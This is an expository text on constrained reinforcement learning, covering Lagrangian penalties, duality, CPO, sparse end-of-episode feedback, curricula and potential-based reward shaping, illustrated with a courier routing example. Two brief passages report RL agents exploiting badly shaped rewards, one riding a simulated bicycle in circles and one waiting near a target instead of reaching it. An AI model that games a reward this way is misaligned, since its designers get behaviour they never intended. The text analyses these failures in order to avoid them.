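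Under Bellman's principle of optimality, which many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point it has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy under average limits may violate this principle. For example, a courier who has just gone to A will be 1 unit late whatever happens next, so no continuation from there meets the limit of 0.5. Going to A makes sense only because the courier goes to C first in the other episodes.

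Randomness may also be unacceptable in itself. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A limit that applies to every episode removes the need for randomness. If a random policy never exceeds its budget, each action it might take must be safe, so the agent can always take the one with the highest expected return without reducing its overall expected return. McMahan and Zhu prove this for anytime limits. Probability limits, like average ones, typically require random policies.

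### How hard it is to find a good policy

Linear programming finds the best randomized policy under limits that apply on average, in time polynomial in the problem's size. Most other versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average load and still exceed that limit in most episodes, as a small knapsack problem shows. Suppose a van can carry 10 kilograms, and the agent decides on three parcels in turn. The first weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 7, and the other two weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 5 each. If the van must never be overloaded, the best choice is the second and third parcels, worth 10. If only the average load must stay within 10 kilograms, the agent can always take the first parcel and take the second 80% of the time, for an average value of 11. This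 solution is easy to compute by starting with the parcel worth most per kilogram, but it overloads the van in four out of five episodes.

When the agent must take or leave whole parcels, it has to compare combinations of them, and each additional parcel doubles the number of combinations. McMahan and Zhu use this correspondence to prove that finding an optimal policy under anytime limits is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no chance events. With two or more such constraints, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard.

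Deterministic policies are also hard to find under an average limit. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the required bounds is NP-hard, in both fixed-length and endless processes. A designer who requires a deterministic policy but keeps an average limit therefore loses that limit's main computational advantage.

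These results concern exact solutions. The table adds what McMahan's two papers establish about approximate ones, for problems with a single constraint and a finite list of states:

| Limit applies to | Best random policy | Best deterministic policy | Approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Deterministic policy with nearly the best return, within the limit |
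| Every episode | NP-hard | NP-hard | Deterministic policy with nearly the best return, within the limit |
| The probability of violation | NP-hard | NP-hard, even to find one that meets the limit | Only if the policy may exceed the limits slightly |

With several constraints, McMahan's 2025 algorithm also requires a small tolerance on each limit, and its running time rises steeply with the number of constraints. It therefore helps to combine requirements where possible. For example, three deadlines that allow no lateness can share one cost for total lateness.

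Hardness results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. McMahan and Zhu show that problems with an anytime limit are tractable if the costs have few digits, because the running total can take only a limited number of values. If a courier may be at most 30 minutes late in total, the state needs 31 budget levels when lateness is recorded in whole minutes and about 1.8 million when it is recorded in milliseconds.

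Rounding can therefore make a problem much smaller, but it has to be conservative. Lu and Yi round each cost up and the starting budget down, so any policy that passes the rounded check also meets the original limit. However, the rounded check may reject an acceptable policy whose costs often fall just below the limit.

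## Setting the penalty

### The Lagrangian and the training loop

A policy gradient method needs a single score for each episode, but a cost signal leaves the designer with two numbers, a return and a total cost. The usual way to combine them is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

J(π) is the policy's average return, J_C(π) is its average total cost and d is the threshold. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the number of points subtracted from the return for each unit of cost. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and term. While λ stays fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise L by maximising the average of return minus λ times cost.

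The designer can fix λ by hand or let the training program adjust it:

1. Start with λ at 0 or some other initial value.
2. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, and record the return and total cost of each.
3. Update the policy as in REINFORCE, using return minus λ times cost in place of the return.
4. Raise λ if the batch's average cost is above the threshold and lower it if the cost is below: λ ← max(0, λ + α (average cost − d)), where α is a small step size.
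5. Go back to step 2.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while the agent exceeds its budget and can fall once the agent is safely within it.

For the courier, the penalised scores are:

| Route | Return | Lateness | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | −4 | 1 | −5 | −6 | −7 |
| ACB | −6 | 1 | −7 | −8 | −9 |
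| BAC | −6 | 3 | −9 | −12 | −15 |
| BCA | −7 | 2 | −9 | −11 | −13 |
| CAB | −7 | 1 | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| CBA | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

ABC has the highest score when λ is below 2, and CBA has the highest when λ is above 2. At exactly 2 they tie, and so does every policy that mixes them. If the threshold is 0.5, the best policy takes each route half the time, but no fixed λ singles that policy out. The courier is late every day when λ is below 2, and never uses its allowance for lateness when λ is above 2. When λ is 2, the half-and-half policy scores no better than always taking ABC.

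### What duality guarantees

For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. A policy that meets the limit has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so its value of L is at least its return. This makes g(λ) an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return within the limit.

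With a threshold of 0.5, the courier's g(λ) is −4 − λ/2 for λ up to 2 and −6 + λ/2 above that. Its lowest value is −5, at λ = 2. The half-and-half policy's average return is also −5, so the gap is zero. If the designer allowed only deterministic policies, the best one within the limit would be CBA, with a return of −6, and the gap would be 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for discounted problems in general, on three conditions:

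- The reward and the costs are bounded.
- At least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare. This is Slater's condition.
- The agent may use any policy, including random ones.

The proof uses the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, which the linear program in the previous section solves for. For any two policies, some third policy has counts halfway between theirs, and so its return and cost are also halfway between theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the threshold, so each further unit of tolerance adds no more return than the one before. For the courier, the best return is −6 + 2d for thresholds d up to 1 and −4 beyond that. The slope of 2 is the multiplier, so one more unit of permitted average lateness reduces travel by 2 units.

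A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy. If its action probabilities can come within ε of any policy's, Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99, and the bound is useless at γ = 1, the natural setting for an end-of-episode cost. The mixing argument still works for episodes of fixed length. In practice, as they acknowledge, many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a bell-shaped distribution, so they can't represent a policy that steers hard left half the time and hard right the other half.

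### The right multiplier may not give the right policy

When the gap is zero, the dual problem gives the right value of λ and the right average return, but training with that λ may not produce the right policy. If the threshold is 0.5, the step size is 0.6, and the courier learns the best route for the current λ before each update, λ rises by 0.3 every time the courier takes ABC. After seven updates it reaches 2.1 and the courier switches to CBA. λ then drops to 1.8, the courier switches back, and the cycle repeats. Average lateness over the cycle is 0.5, as required, but under the saved policy the courier is either always late or never late, depending on when training stopped.

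*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. A weighted reward gives 1 point per step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ points in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves less than the two thirds that the regions require. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

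Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state, train one policy for all multiplier values, and keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. The agent then switches between behaviours, and its long-run averages meet the limits. The guarantee again requires that some policy meet the limits with a margin. Sootla and colleagues consider it unclear whether the method can satisfy a constraint almost surely, which a limit on every episode would require.

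The state-augmented agent in the monitoring task also changed behaviour as soon as λ₁ passed 1. The ordinary loop first had to retrain its policy, which took about 8,000 more runs while the multiplier kept growing.

A simpler fix for tasks with separate episodes and one constraint is to save one policy from each side of the switch and choose between them at random before every episode. The courier, for example, would toss a coin each morning. But most end-of-episode constraints apply to every episode, as the previous section explained, so the designer usually wouldn't want this mixture.

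### A threshold of zero

Many end-of-episode constraints allow no violations, so d = 0 and the update in step 4 becomes λ ← λ + α × average cost. Since the cost can't be negative, λ can never fall.

This does no harm in the ideal version of the courier's training. With a step size of 0.6, λ reaches 2.4 after four updates, the courier switches to CBA, the cost drops to 0 and λ stays where it is. But a real policy network always has some chance of choosing a late route. If its average lateness settles at 0.01, λ grows by 0.006 per update, or by 60 over 10,000 updates. A single late episode in a batch then outweighs every difference in route length, and the updates become very noisy. λ also keeps what it accumulated early in training, when the agent was late because it hadn't learned anything yet.

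Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below 0. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the condition mild in practice, since designers usually know some policy that meets the constraint comfortably. With zero tolerance there is no such policy, so guarantees that assume one no longer apply. One of them limits the size of the multiplier. According to *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022), the best λ is at most

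(best return within the limit − return of a policy with room to spare) / (that policy's room to spare)

The courier's values give (−5 + 6)/0.5 = 2 with a threshold of 0.5, which is exactly right. The expression becomes 0/0 when the threshold is 0.

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020) notes that conditions weaker than Slater's can also keep the set of optimal multipliers bounded. None of them can help when d = 0, because raising λ then never raises g(λ), so if one multiplier is optimal, every larger one is too.

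*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) gives a more serious negative result. In some problems without Slater's condition, an agent that learns from another policy's data cannot be sure of achieving zero violation. These are worst cases, and the courier's problem is much easier.

The penalised problem can still have the right solution. With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is zero even without Slater's condition, because linear programs have no gap whenever a solution exists. Some finite λ is therefore always large enough. For the courier, any λ above 2 selects only CBA, so the problem with mixtures does not arise. Zero tolerance is the best case for a fixed weight because any sufficiently large value works.

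The λ needed to prevent lateness can be very large if the outcome depends on chance. A shortcut that saves 2 units of travel every day but makes the courier 1 unit late on one day in a hundred remains attractive until λ exceeds 200. With continuous choices, there may be no λ large enough to prevent lateness entirely. If being x units late saves √x units of travel, the penalised gain √x − λx is greatest at x = 1/(4λ²). The best choice is therefore to be 0.0025 units late at λ = 10, and some lateness remains optimal however large λ is.

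A designer who still wants a learned multiplier can cap it, make it decay after batches without violations, or train with a small positive threshold. A threshold of 0.01 restores Slater's condition for the courier, because CBA's violation rate is now strictly below the threshold. The best policy then takes ABC once in a hundred episodes. If the trained agent always takes its most probable action instead of sampling, it takes CBA every time.

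### How large to make a fixed weight

In problems without chance events, the designer can sometimes calculate a sufficient weight. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, study vehicles that must reach a target state without colliding and with little fuel. Their reward includes a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for a collision. They prove that the policy that maximizes this reward also solves the constrained problem if the penalty exceeds the bonus and the bonus exceeds the highest fuel cost of any run under a policy that meets the constraints. Every successful run then scores above zero, and every other run scores zero or less. If the courier received a bonus for an on-time route instead of a penalty for lateness, a bonus above 6, the length of CBA, would satisfy this rule.

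To find the highest fuel cost, Ni and colleagues first train agents on simpler versions of the task, in which the goal is to finish quickly and fuel doesn't matter. The extra training is worthwhile because a weight chosen only to be very large can make learning numerically unstable.

Without such a calculation, the designer has to experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1000 in five simulated environments. For each environment, it recorded the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return. This weight was 1 in a small navigation task, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others. A weight that works in one environment may therefore reduce the return too much in another. The critical weight also depends on the units of the cost, so the courier's 2 per minute becomes 1/30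 per second.

The range of usable penalty weights can also be narrow. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, with a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot ran outside the zone and incurred huge costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

### Why learned multipliers oscillate

Adjusting λ automatically avoids this search, but OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, warns that results are sensitive to the initial λ and its step size. The agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may violate the constraint if either is too small.

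Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the problem in terms of control engineering. The usual update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps rising until the cost has fallen to the threshold, by which time it is often too high. The cost then drops well below the threshold, λ slowly declines, and the agent starts violating the constraint again. Their remedy adds two terms:

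λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (recent rise in cost))

where e is the current average cost minus the threshold, and the three K values are constants. The first term responds to the violation immediately, and the third responds while the cost is still rising. In their experiments, this improved performance and made the results less sensitive to the settings. It has a further advantage when the threshold is 0: the first and third terms shrink as the cost falls, so λ can come down even though the sum of past violations can't.

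Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge even with a single multiplier, and finds it worse when a network assigns a different multiplier to each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, with the standard update and the three-term version as special cases. The method reduced oscillation, but it has been tested only in simulation.

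Another approach, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a term that grows with the square of the violation, so large violations incur an extra penalty even before λ rises. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that this steadied both λ and the policy, and that the agent reached the safety threshold much faster. The extra term adds almost no computation. A standard algorithm took about 10 seconds to train with or without it, while the paper's own method took 29 seconds because it relies on repeated random sampling during training.

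### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues avoid the lag by computing the multiplier from scratch at each update. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the return and the cost. It then looks for the change that improves the return most while keeping the estimated cost within the threshold and altering the action probabilities only slightly. Solving this problem also gives the multiplier. If no small change would meet the threshold, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step to lower the cost.

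In tests with simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it in the simpler tasks. With a learned multiplier, the robots usually met the constraint by the end of training, but their cost often overshot or undershot the limit on the way. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1000 kept simpler robots safe but could greatly reduce their return.

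CPO's formal guarantee is weaker than these results. If the current policy meets the limit, the next one may exceed it by up to

√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest allowed change in the policy and ε_C measures how much the new actions could raise the cost in the worst state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.01, the bound is 14 units of cost, and at γ = 1 there is no bound at all. With a threshold of 0, CPO also has to start with recovery steps, and it ignores the reward until it estimates that one small change could remove the remaining cost.

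### Penalising only infeasible episodes

The Lagrangian penalizes every unit of cost, even in episodes that stay within the limit. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) penalizes only infeasible episodes, subtracting λ times the total cost from their return. The state includes the cost so far.

In their example, an agent chooses among three paths. Two have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the average cost must not exceed 4. The agent must take each path at least 10% of the time. Under the Lagrangian, the third path scores higher only if 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, so λ must be above 2.5. If only infeasible episodes incur a penalty, 3 must exceed 8 − 5λ, so λ only has to be above 1. Both methods lead to the same policy, which takes the third path 80% of the time and has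 an average reward of 4. Neither finds the best policy, which takes the third path half the time and has an average cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that every λ above a certain value leads to a policy within the average limit. That value is a difference in returns divided by

threshold − (largest average cost that a policy can incur in feasible episodes)

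where infeasible episodes count as zero in the average. If the threshold is 0, this divisor is 0 and the theorem gives no usable value. It is also 0 whenever some policy can use up its allowance exactly in every episode. With zero tolerance, moreover, the method is no different from the Lagrangian penalty, because feasible episodes have no cost to charge for.

The method therefore has an advantage only in problems with a positive allowance, which are the only ones the experiments cover. In two simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 15, it earned the highest reward of the four algorithms compared while meeting the limit, averaged over five runs. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, although it had done well in the tests by Achiam and colleagues.

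### Ranking the episodes in a batch

In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) study a constraint that can be checked only at the last step, which none of the experiments above had. Their agent controls the engine of a hybrid vehicle for 3,605 steps, and the battery must finish between 54.8% and 55.2% full. If it doesn't, the agent receives a penalty at the last step.

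The method runs 48 episodes in parallel and uses their average return as the baseline, so it needs no second network to predict returns. At each step, it subtracts the average remaining return from each episode's own and divides the difference by the spread across episodes. It then adds 0.5 for feasible episodes and, for infeasible ones, subtracts an amount that grows with their distance from the band. The resulting number determines how strongly the update reinforces the episode's actions. The weight on that distance rises by 1%, up to a cap, after any batch in which fewer than 99% of episodes are feasible, and falls by 0.5% otherwise.

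Over the last fifth of training, 75.4% of episodes were feasible on average across four runs, compared with 27.4% across three runs of Proximal Policy Optimization with a learned multiplier. The average return was within 3.7% of the best possible. This is a large improvement on a hard problem, but about a quarter of the trips still ended outside the band, and the result comes from a single task.

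The learned multiplier λ behaved as the zero-threshold analysis predicts. It rises with the average violation and can fall only after a batch with no violations. Such batches occurred in only one of the four runs, so λ stayed near its cap of 350 and acted almost as a fixed weight. In single runs with different caps, 39.8% of episodes were feasible with a cap of 100, 79.7% with 350 and 49.2% with 1000. According to Rownak and colleagues, the largest cap made the updates too noisy.

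They also prove that feasible episodes receive more reinforcement on average than infeasible ones if the ranking weight is high enough. In the experiment, the cap of 0.1 kept the weight too low for the proof to cover near misses. For the proof to apply, every infeasible episode would generally have to miss the band by more than 20 times the tolerance, so the evidence for the ranking is the measured improvement rather than the proof.

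### A fixed weight on factory schedules

Solozabal and colleagues chose the simplest option for their factory schedules with limited idle time, a threshold of 0 and a weight set by hand. The agent minimises the finishing time plus λ times the excess idle time, with λ = 1. They tested it on 50 problems of each size against a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining them, and OR-Tools, a general-purpose optimisation program that they stopped after an hour. The agent proposes 40 schedules for each problem and keeps the best. Lower values are better:

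| Jobs × machines | Trained agent | Genetic algorithm | OR-Tools after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 360.4 (1.4 seconds) | 343.7 (92 seconds) | 221.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 860.2 (3.1 seconds) | 1117.0 (257 seconds) | 593.5 |
| 20 × 20 | 1573.0 (5.2 seconds) | 2476.0 (578 seconds) | 1221.0 |
| 25 × 25 | 2745.0 (7.8 seconds) | 4453.2 (1,079 seconds) | 2075.0 |

The agent beats the genetic algorithm on all but the smallest problems and is far faster. Its results are 63% worse than OR-Tools' on the smallest problems and about 30% worse on the two largest sizes. The speed comparison excludes training, which took about six hours for the 15 × 15 problems (4,000 rounds of 5.4 seconds). The speed is worth these drawbacks for a factory that needs a new schedule every few minutes, provided the schedules are usable.

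The results don't show whether they are, because Solozabal and colleagues report only the combined figure, not how often the agent met the idle-time limit. For a schedule that meets the limit, the combined figure is just the finishing time. Without the limit, the agent's schedules for 15 × 15 problems finished after 143.6 units on average, so a combined figure of 860.2 probably includes a lot of excess idle time.

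A weight of 1 may also be too low to enforce the limit, even with perfect training. A schedule that exceeds the limit by 5 units but finishes 6 units sooner than a compliant one gets a better score. The OR-Tools figures have the same weakness, because that program minimised the same sum. To check whether λ = 1 is enough, the designer would have to count the feasible schedules, raise λ and count again.

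## Learning from one verdict per episode

Raising λ helps only if some of the agent's attempts have a lower constraint cost than others. When the only feedback is one accept-or-reject verdict per episode, an untrained agent may collect thousands of rejections and no acceptances. This sparse signal causes two separate problems. The agent rarely finds a feasible episode, and a verdict on the whole episode doesn't show which step caused a rejection. Most remedies help with one problem more than the other.

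### Feasible episodes are rare

A courier who picks stops at random finds CBA one time in six. With ten stops and one feasible order, the chance is 1 in 3,628,800. Success can also be rare in long episodes, even when each step is easy. An agent that must get 50 independent steps right, and gets each right 90% of the time, succeeds in about one episode in 194.

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is feasible. A batch of 100 then contains no feasible episode about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one requires a batch of about 3,000. If every infeasible episode gets the same score, all the scores in a batch with no feasible episode equal their average. With that average as the baseline, G − b is 0 for every episode and the policy doesn't change.

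If the agent also receives its usual reward, the policy does change, but it may change in the wrong direction. If a batch contains each of the courier's five late routes once, and each loses the same number of points, the shortest still scores best. The courier becomes more likely to start with A, just as it did without a penalty, and CBA becomes even rarer.

Solozabal and colleagues say that uniformly bad rewards for infeasible solutions can flatten the objective function. In the ten-stop problem, suppose the feasible route scores −20 and every other route scores −100. A random policy averages −99.99998, and a policy ten times as likely to find the feasible route averages −99.9998. This improvement is far too small to detect in a batch of ordinary size.

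### One verdict covers many steps

Working out which steps caused an outcome is called credit assignment. Suppose an episode has 40 two-way choices, only one of which decides the verdict, and the agent makes all of them at random. REINFORCE multiplies every choice's update by the same number, so it adjusts all 40 by the same amount, say one unit. Over 100 episodes, the decisive choice moves 100 units in the right direction, and each of the others drifts about 10 units in a random direction. If the same network parameters control all 40 choices, the 39 drifts can add up to about 62 units of noise.

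Averaging over enough episodes still isolates the decisive choice, but it can take a very large number of them. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analyses the two standard ways of estimating how good an action is. The first averages the returns of complete episodes, and the number of states whose estimates a delayed reward disturbs can grow exponentially with the delay. The second updates each estimate from the estimate for the next step, and the number of updates needed to remove the initial error grows exponentially with the delay.

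### Grading the violation

If the check returns the amount of the violation, the simplest remedy is to base the penalty on it. Solozabal and colleagues penalise the total excess idle time, so two schedules that both break the limit usually get different scores, and the agent can learn even from a batch with no feasible schedules. They argue that without this relaxation the agent would hardly ever reach the feasible region.

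However, a route with a smaller violation isn't always closer to a solution. Route BCA is 2 units late, and swapping its first two stops makes it feasible. Route ABC is only 1 unit late, but the courier would have to reverse the whole order to make it feasible. In a batch with the five late routes and no CBA, average lateness is 1 unit for routes that start with A or C and 2.5 for routes that start with B. The agent learns to avoid starting with B, but not to prefer C to A.

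For constraints on the final state, such as reaching a target, designers often add a guidance reward that grows as the agent gets closer. Ni and colleagues warn that an agent may maximise this reward without ever reaching the target. If arrival earns 1 point and ends the episode, while waiting nearby earns 0.1 per step, an agent with 40 steps left earns more by waiting. Their guarantee that the best policy solves the original problem therefore holds only when the guidance weight is zero. But an agent can hardly learn the full task from scratch without guidance, so they use guidance only on simpler versions of the task. The policies learned there then help the agent learn the full task without guidance.

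### Checking prefixes

If violations are permanent and a reviewer can judge any prefix of an episode, the reviewer can find the first violating step with a few extra verdicts. The reviewer judges the first half of a rejected episode to learn which half contains the first violation, then judges the prefix ending at the midpoint of that half, and so on until one step remains. Ten such verdicts are enough for an episode of 1,000 steps.

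That step may come well after the mistake. In the earlier factory example, the idle time passes its limit 5 units after the agent's last chance to prevent it. Prefix checks shorten the stretch over which the agent has to assign credit, but they don't eliminate it.

Stop signals provide similar information. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that an observer can interrupt, such as a self-driving car with an uneasy passenger. Each action has a hidden cost, and the probability of an interruption at step h is

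1 / (1 + exp(−(c₁ + … + c_h − b)))

where b is a constant that sets how tolerant the observer is. Every step without an interruption is also evidence that the costs so far are low. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action in a given state shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. They contrast this with earlier work in which feedback arrives only at the end of an episode, which doesn't support such a bound for each action separately.

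Their formula also shows why very bad episodes are uninformative. When the accumulated cost equals b, one more unit raises the probability of interruption from 50% to 73%. When the cost is already 5 units above b, one more unit raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and the agent would need many episodes to detect the difference.

### Tightening the threshold during training

A designer can make feasible episodes common at first by starting with a loose threshold and tightening it in stages. All six courier routes have a lateness of at most 3, five have at most 2, four have at most 1, and only one has 0. In larger problems, if each new threshold admits the best fifth of the current policy's episodes, and training then makes such episodes typical, five stages are enough to reach results that only one random episode in 3,125 would achieve.

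*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses this approach in a setting where the agent earns its reward only if the entire episode stays within the cost budget. A single policy could instead be trained to take the budget as an input, but the paper describes this as impractical for language models because every combination of prompt and budget would need its own attempts. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) trains an agent to imitate its own good episodes, and starts with a relaxed limit to collect more of them. Many early episodes broke the strict limit, but a considerable number were good, and the relaxed start clearly improved the final results.

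Tightening the limit can also lead the agent away from the solution. With a lateness limit of 1, the courier's best route is ABC. Suppose that by the time the limit drops to 0, the policy goes to A first 99% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between the available stops. It then finds CBA once in 400 episodes, compared with once in six before training. The designer should tighten the limit before the policy has settled, or keep the policy fairly random until the final limit is in place.

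*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) first trains agents on the task without the full set of constraint terms, then switches to the complete reward. This helped most when the constraints had high weights and made the task much harder to learn, but in some environments a policy that had succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second. The results also depended heavily on the setting that determines when to switch.

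A limit can also tighten within an episode. *ROI-Constrained Bidding via Curriculum-Guided Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a program that buys advertising and must finish with a return on investment of at least L. At time t of a bidding period of length T, its training reward uses the provisional limit

L_t = (1 − b (1 − t/T)³) L

where b sets how far the limit is relaxed at the start. With b = 0.5, the limit is half of L at the start, 94% of L halfway through and L at the end. This suits a constraint that later actions can repair: the agent gets feedback at every step, and a poor early return costs it little while there is still time to recover.

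### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds the change in potential at every step. Riding away from the goal then loses exactly what riding towards it gained. Applied to a cost without discounting, the shaped cost of step t is

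c′ₜ = cₜ + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

When these are added up over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_last)] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₁)

where s_last is the state before the final step. The shaped total is therefore the original total plus Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₁). If every episode starts in the same state and Φ is 0 in every final state, shaping shifts every total by the same constant, −Φ(s₁), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

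For the courier, a useful potential is the lateness so far plus the lateness that each remaining stop would have if the courier drove straight there. This takes only a few additions to compute. The potential is 0 at the depot and, by definition, 0 after the last stop, where the courier receives the actual lateness as a cost. The shaped costs are:

| Route | First move | Second move | Third move | Total |
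|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| BCA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CAB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, but the agent now receives the cost when it makes the moves that cause it. Going to A first incurs a cost of 1 immediately, although no parcel is late yet.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer wants the courier to visit distant stops early and sets Φ to minus the distance from the depot, without resetting it at the end. ABC ends at C, 3 units away, so its shaped total is 1 − 3 = −2. CBA ends at A and gets 0 − 1 = −1, so the late route now looks better. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) build the condition into their theorem by subtracting the potential of the final state from the final cost. With a discount factor γ, the shaping term becomes γΦ(sₜ₊₁)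 − Φ(sₜ). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that its total depends only on the start state, the end state and the length of the episode. If the final potential is 0, the total depends only on the start state.

Shaping a cost requires more care than shaping a reward because a cost has a threshold. If Φ(s₁) is 2, every episode's total cost falls by 2, so the designer must also lower the threshold by 2 to avoid allowing 2 more units of violation. This adjustment is unnecessary if the potential is zero at the start. Shaped costs can also be negative, so a program that tracks the remaining budget should use the original costs. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) avoids both complications by shaping only the reward.

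Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* later showed that the converse still holds in some cases where the designer knows which transitions are possible, and *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends the result to costs with no upper limit, under some technical conditions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the potential may also depend on time, which is useful when an episode has a deadline. The same paper describes a method for turning arbitrary extra rewards into potential-based ones. Other researchers later showed that this method can change the best policy, and proposed an alternative that gradually reduces the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

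The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how fast the agent finds it. In REINFORCE without discounting, the shaped cost from step t onwards equals the original remaining cost minus Φ(sₜ), so the potential acts as a baseline. If a second network already predicts the remaining cost well, shaping adds little. It helps more when the agent has no good predictor yet but the designer knows something about the problem, such as the courier's travel times. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that learning can still be exponentially slow, because a fixed potential leaves the original delayed reward in place. This criticism is fair for a poor potential, but it doesn't apply to a perfect one, which equals the lowest expected remaining cost. The best achievable shaped cost is then zero from every state, according to the lecture notes.

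### RUDDER: credit from changes in a prediction

When the designer can't write down a potential, a network may learn something similar from completed episodes. RUDDER trains a network to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far, then rewards each step with the change in that prediction. This turns credit assignment into an ordinary prediction problem. The best policies stay the same as long as the redistributed rewards add up to the original return.

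For a courier who chooses at random, the average lateness is 1.33 at the depot, 1 after going to A, 2.5 after B and 0.5 after C. A perfect predictor therefore attributes a reduction of 0.83 to C, an increase of 1.17 to B and a reduction of 0.33 to A, even though going to A makes lateness unavoidable. This method of assigning credit compares each move with the current policy's average result, so a mistake can look like progress when the alternatives are worse on average. As the policy improves, the expected lateness at the depot falls below 1, and going to A then counts as increasing it. This is why RUDDER keeps updating its predictions during training.

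On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than methods that average complete episodes, and exponentially faster than methods that pass estimates back step by step. On Atari games it improved the scores of Proximal Policy Optimization, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

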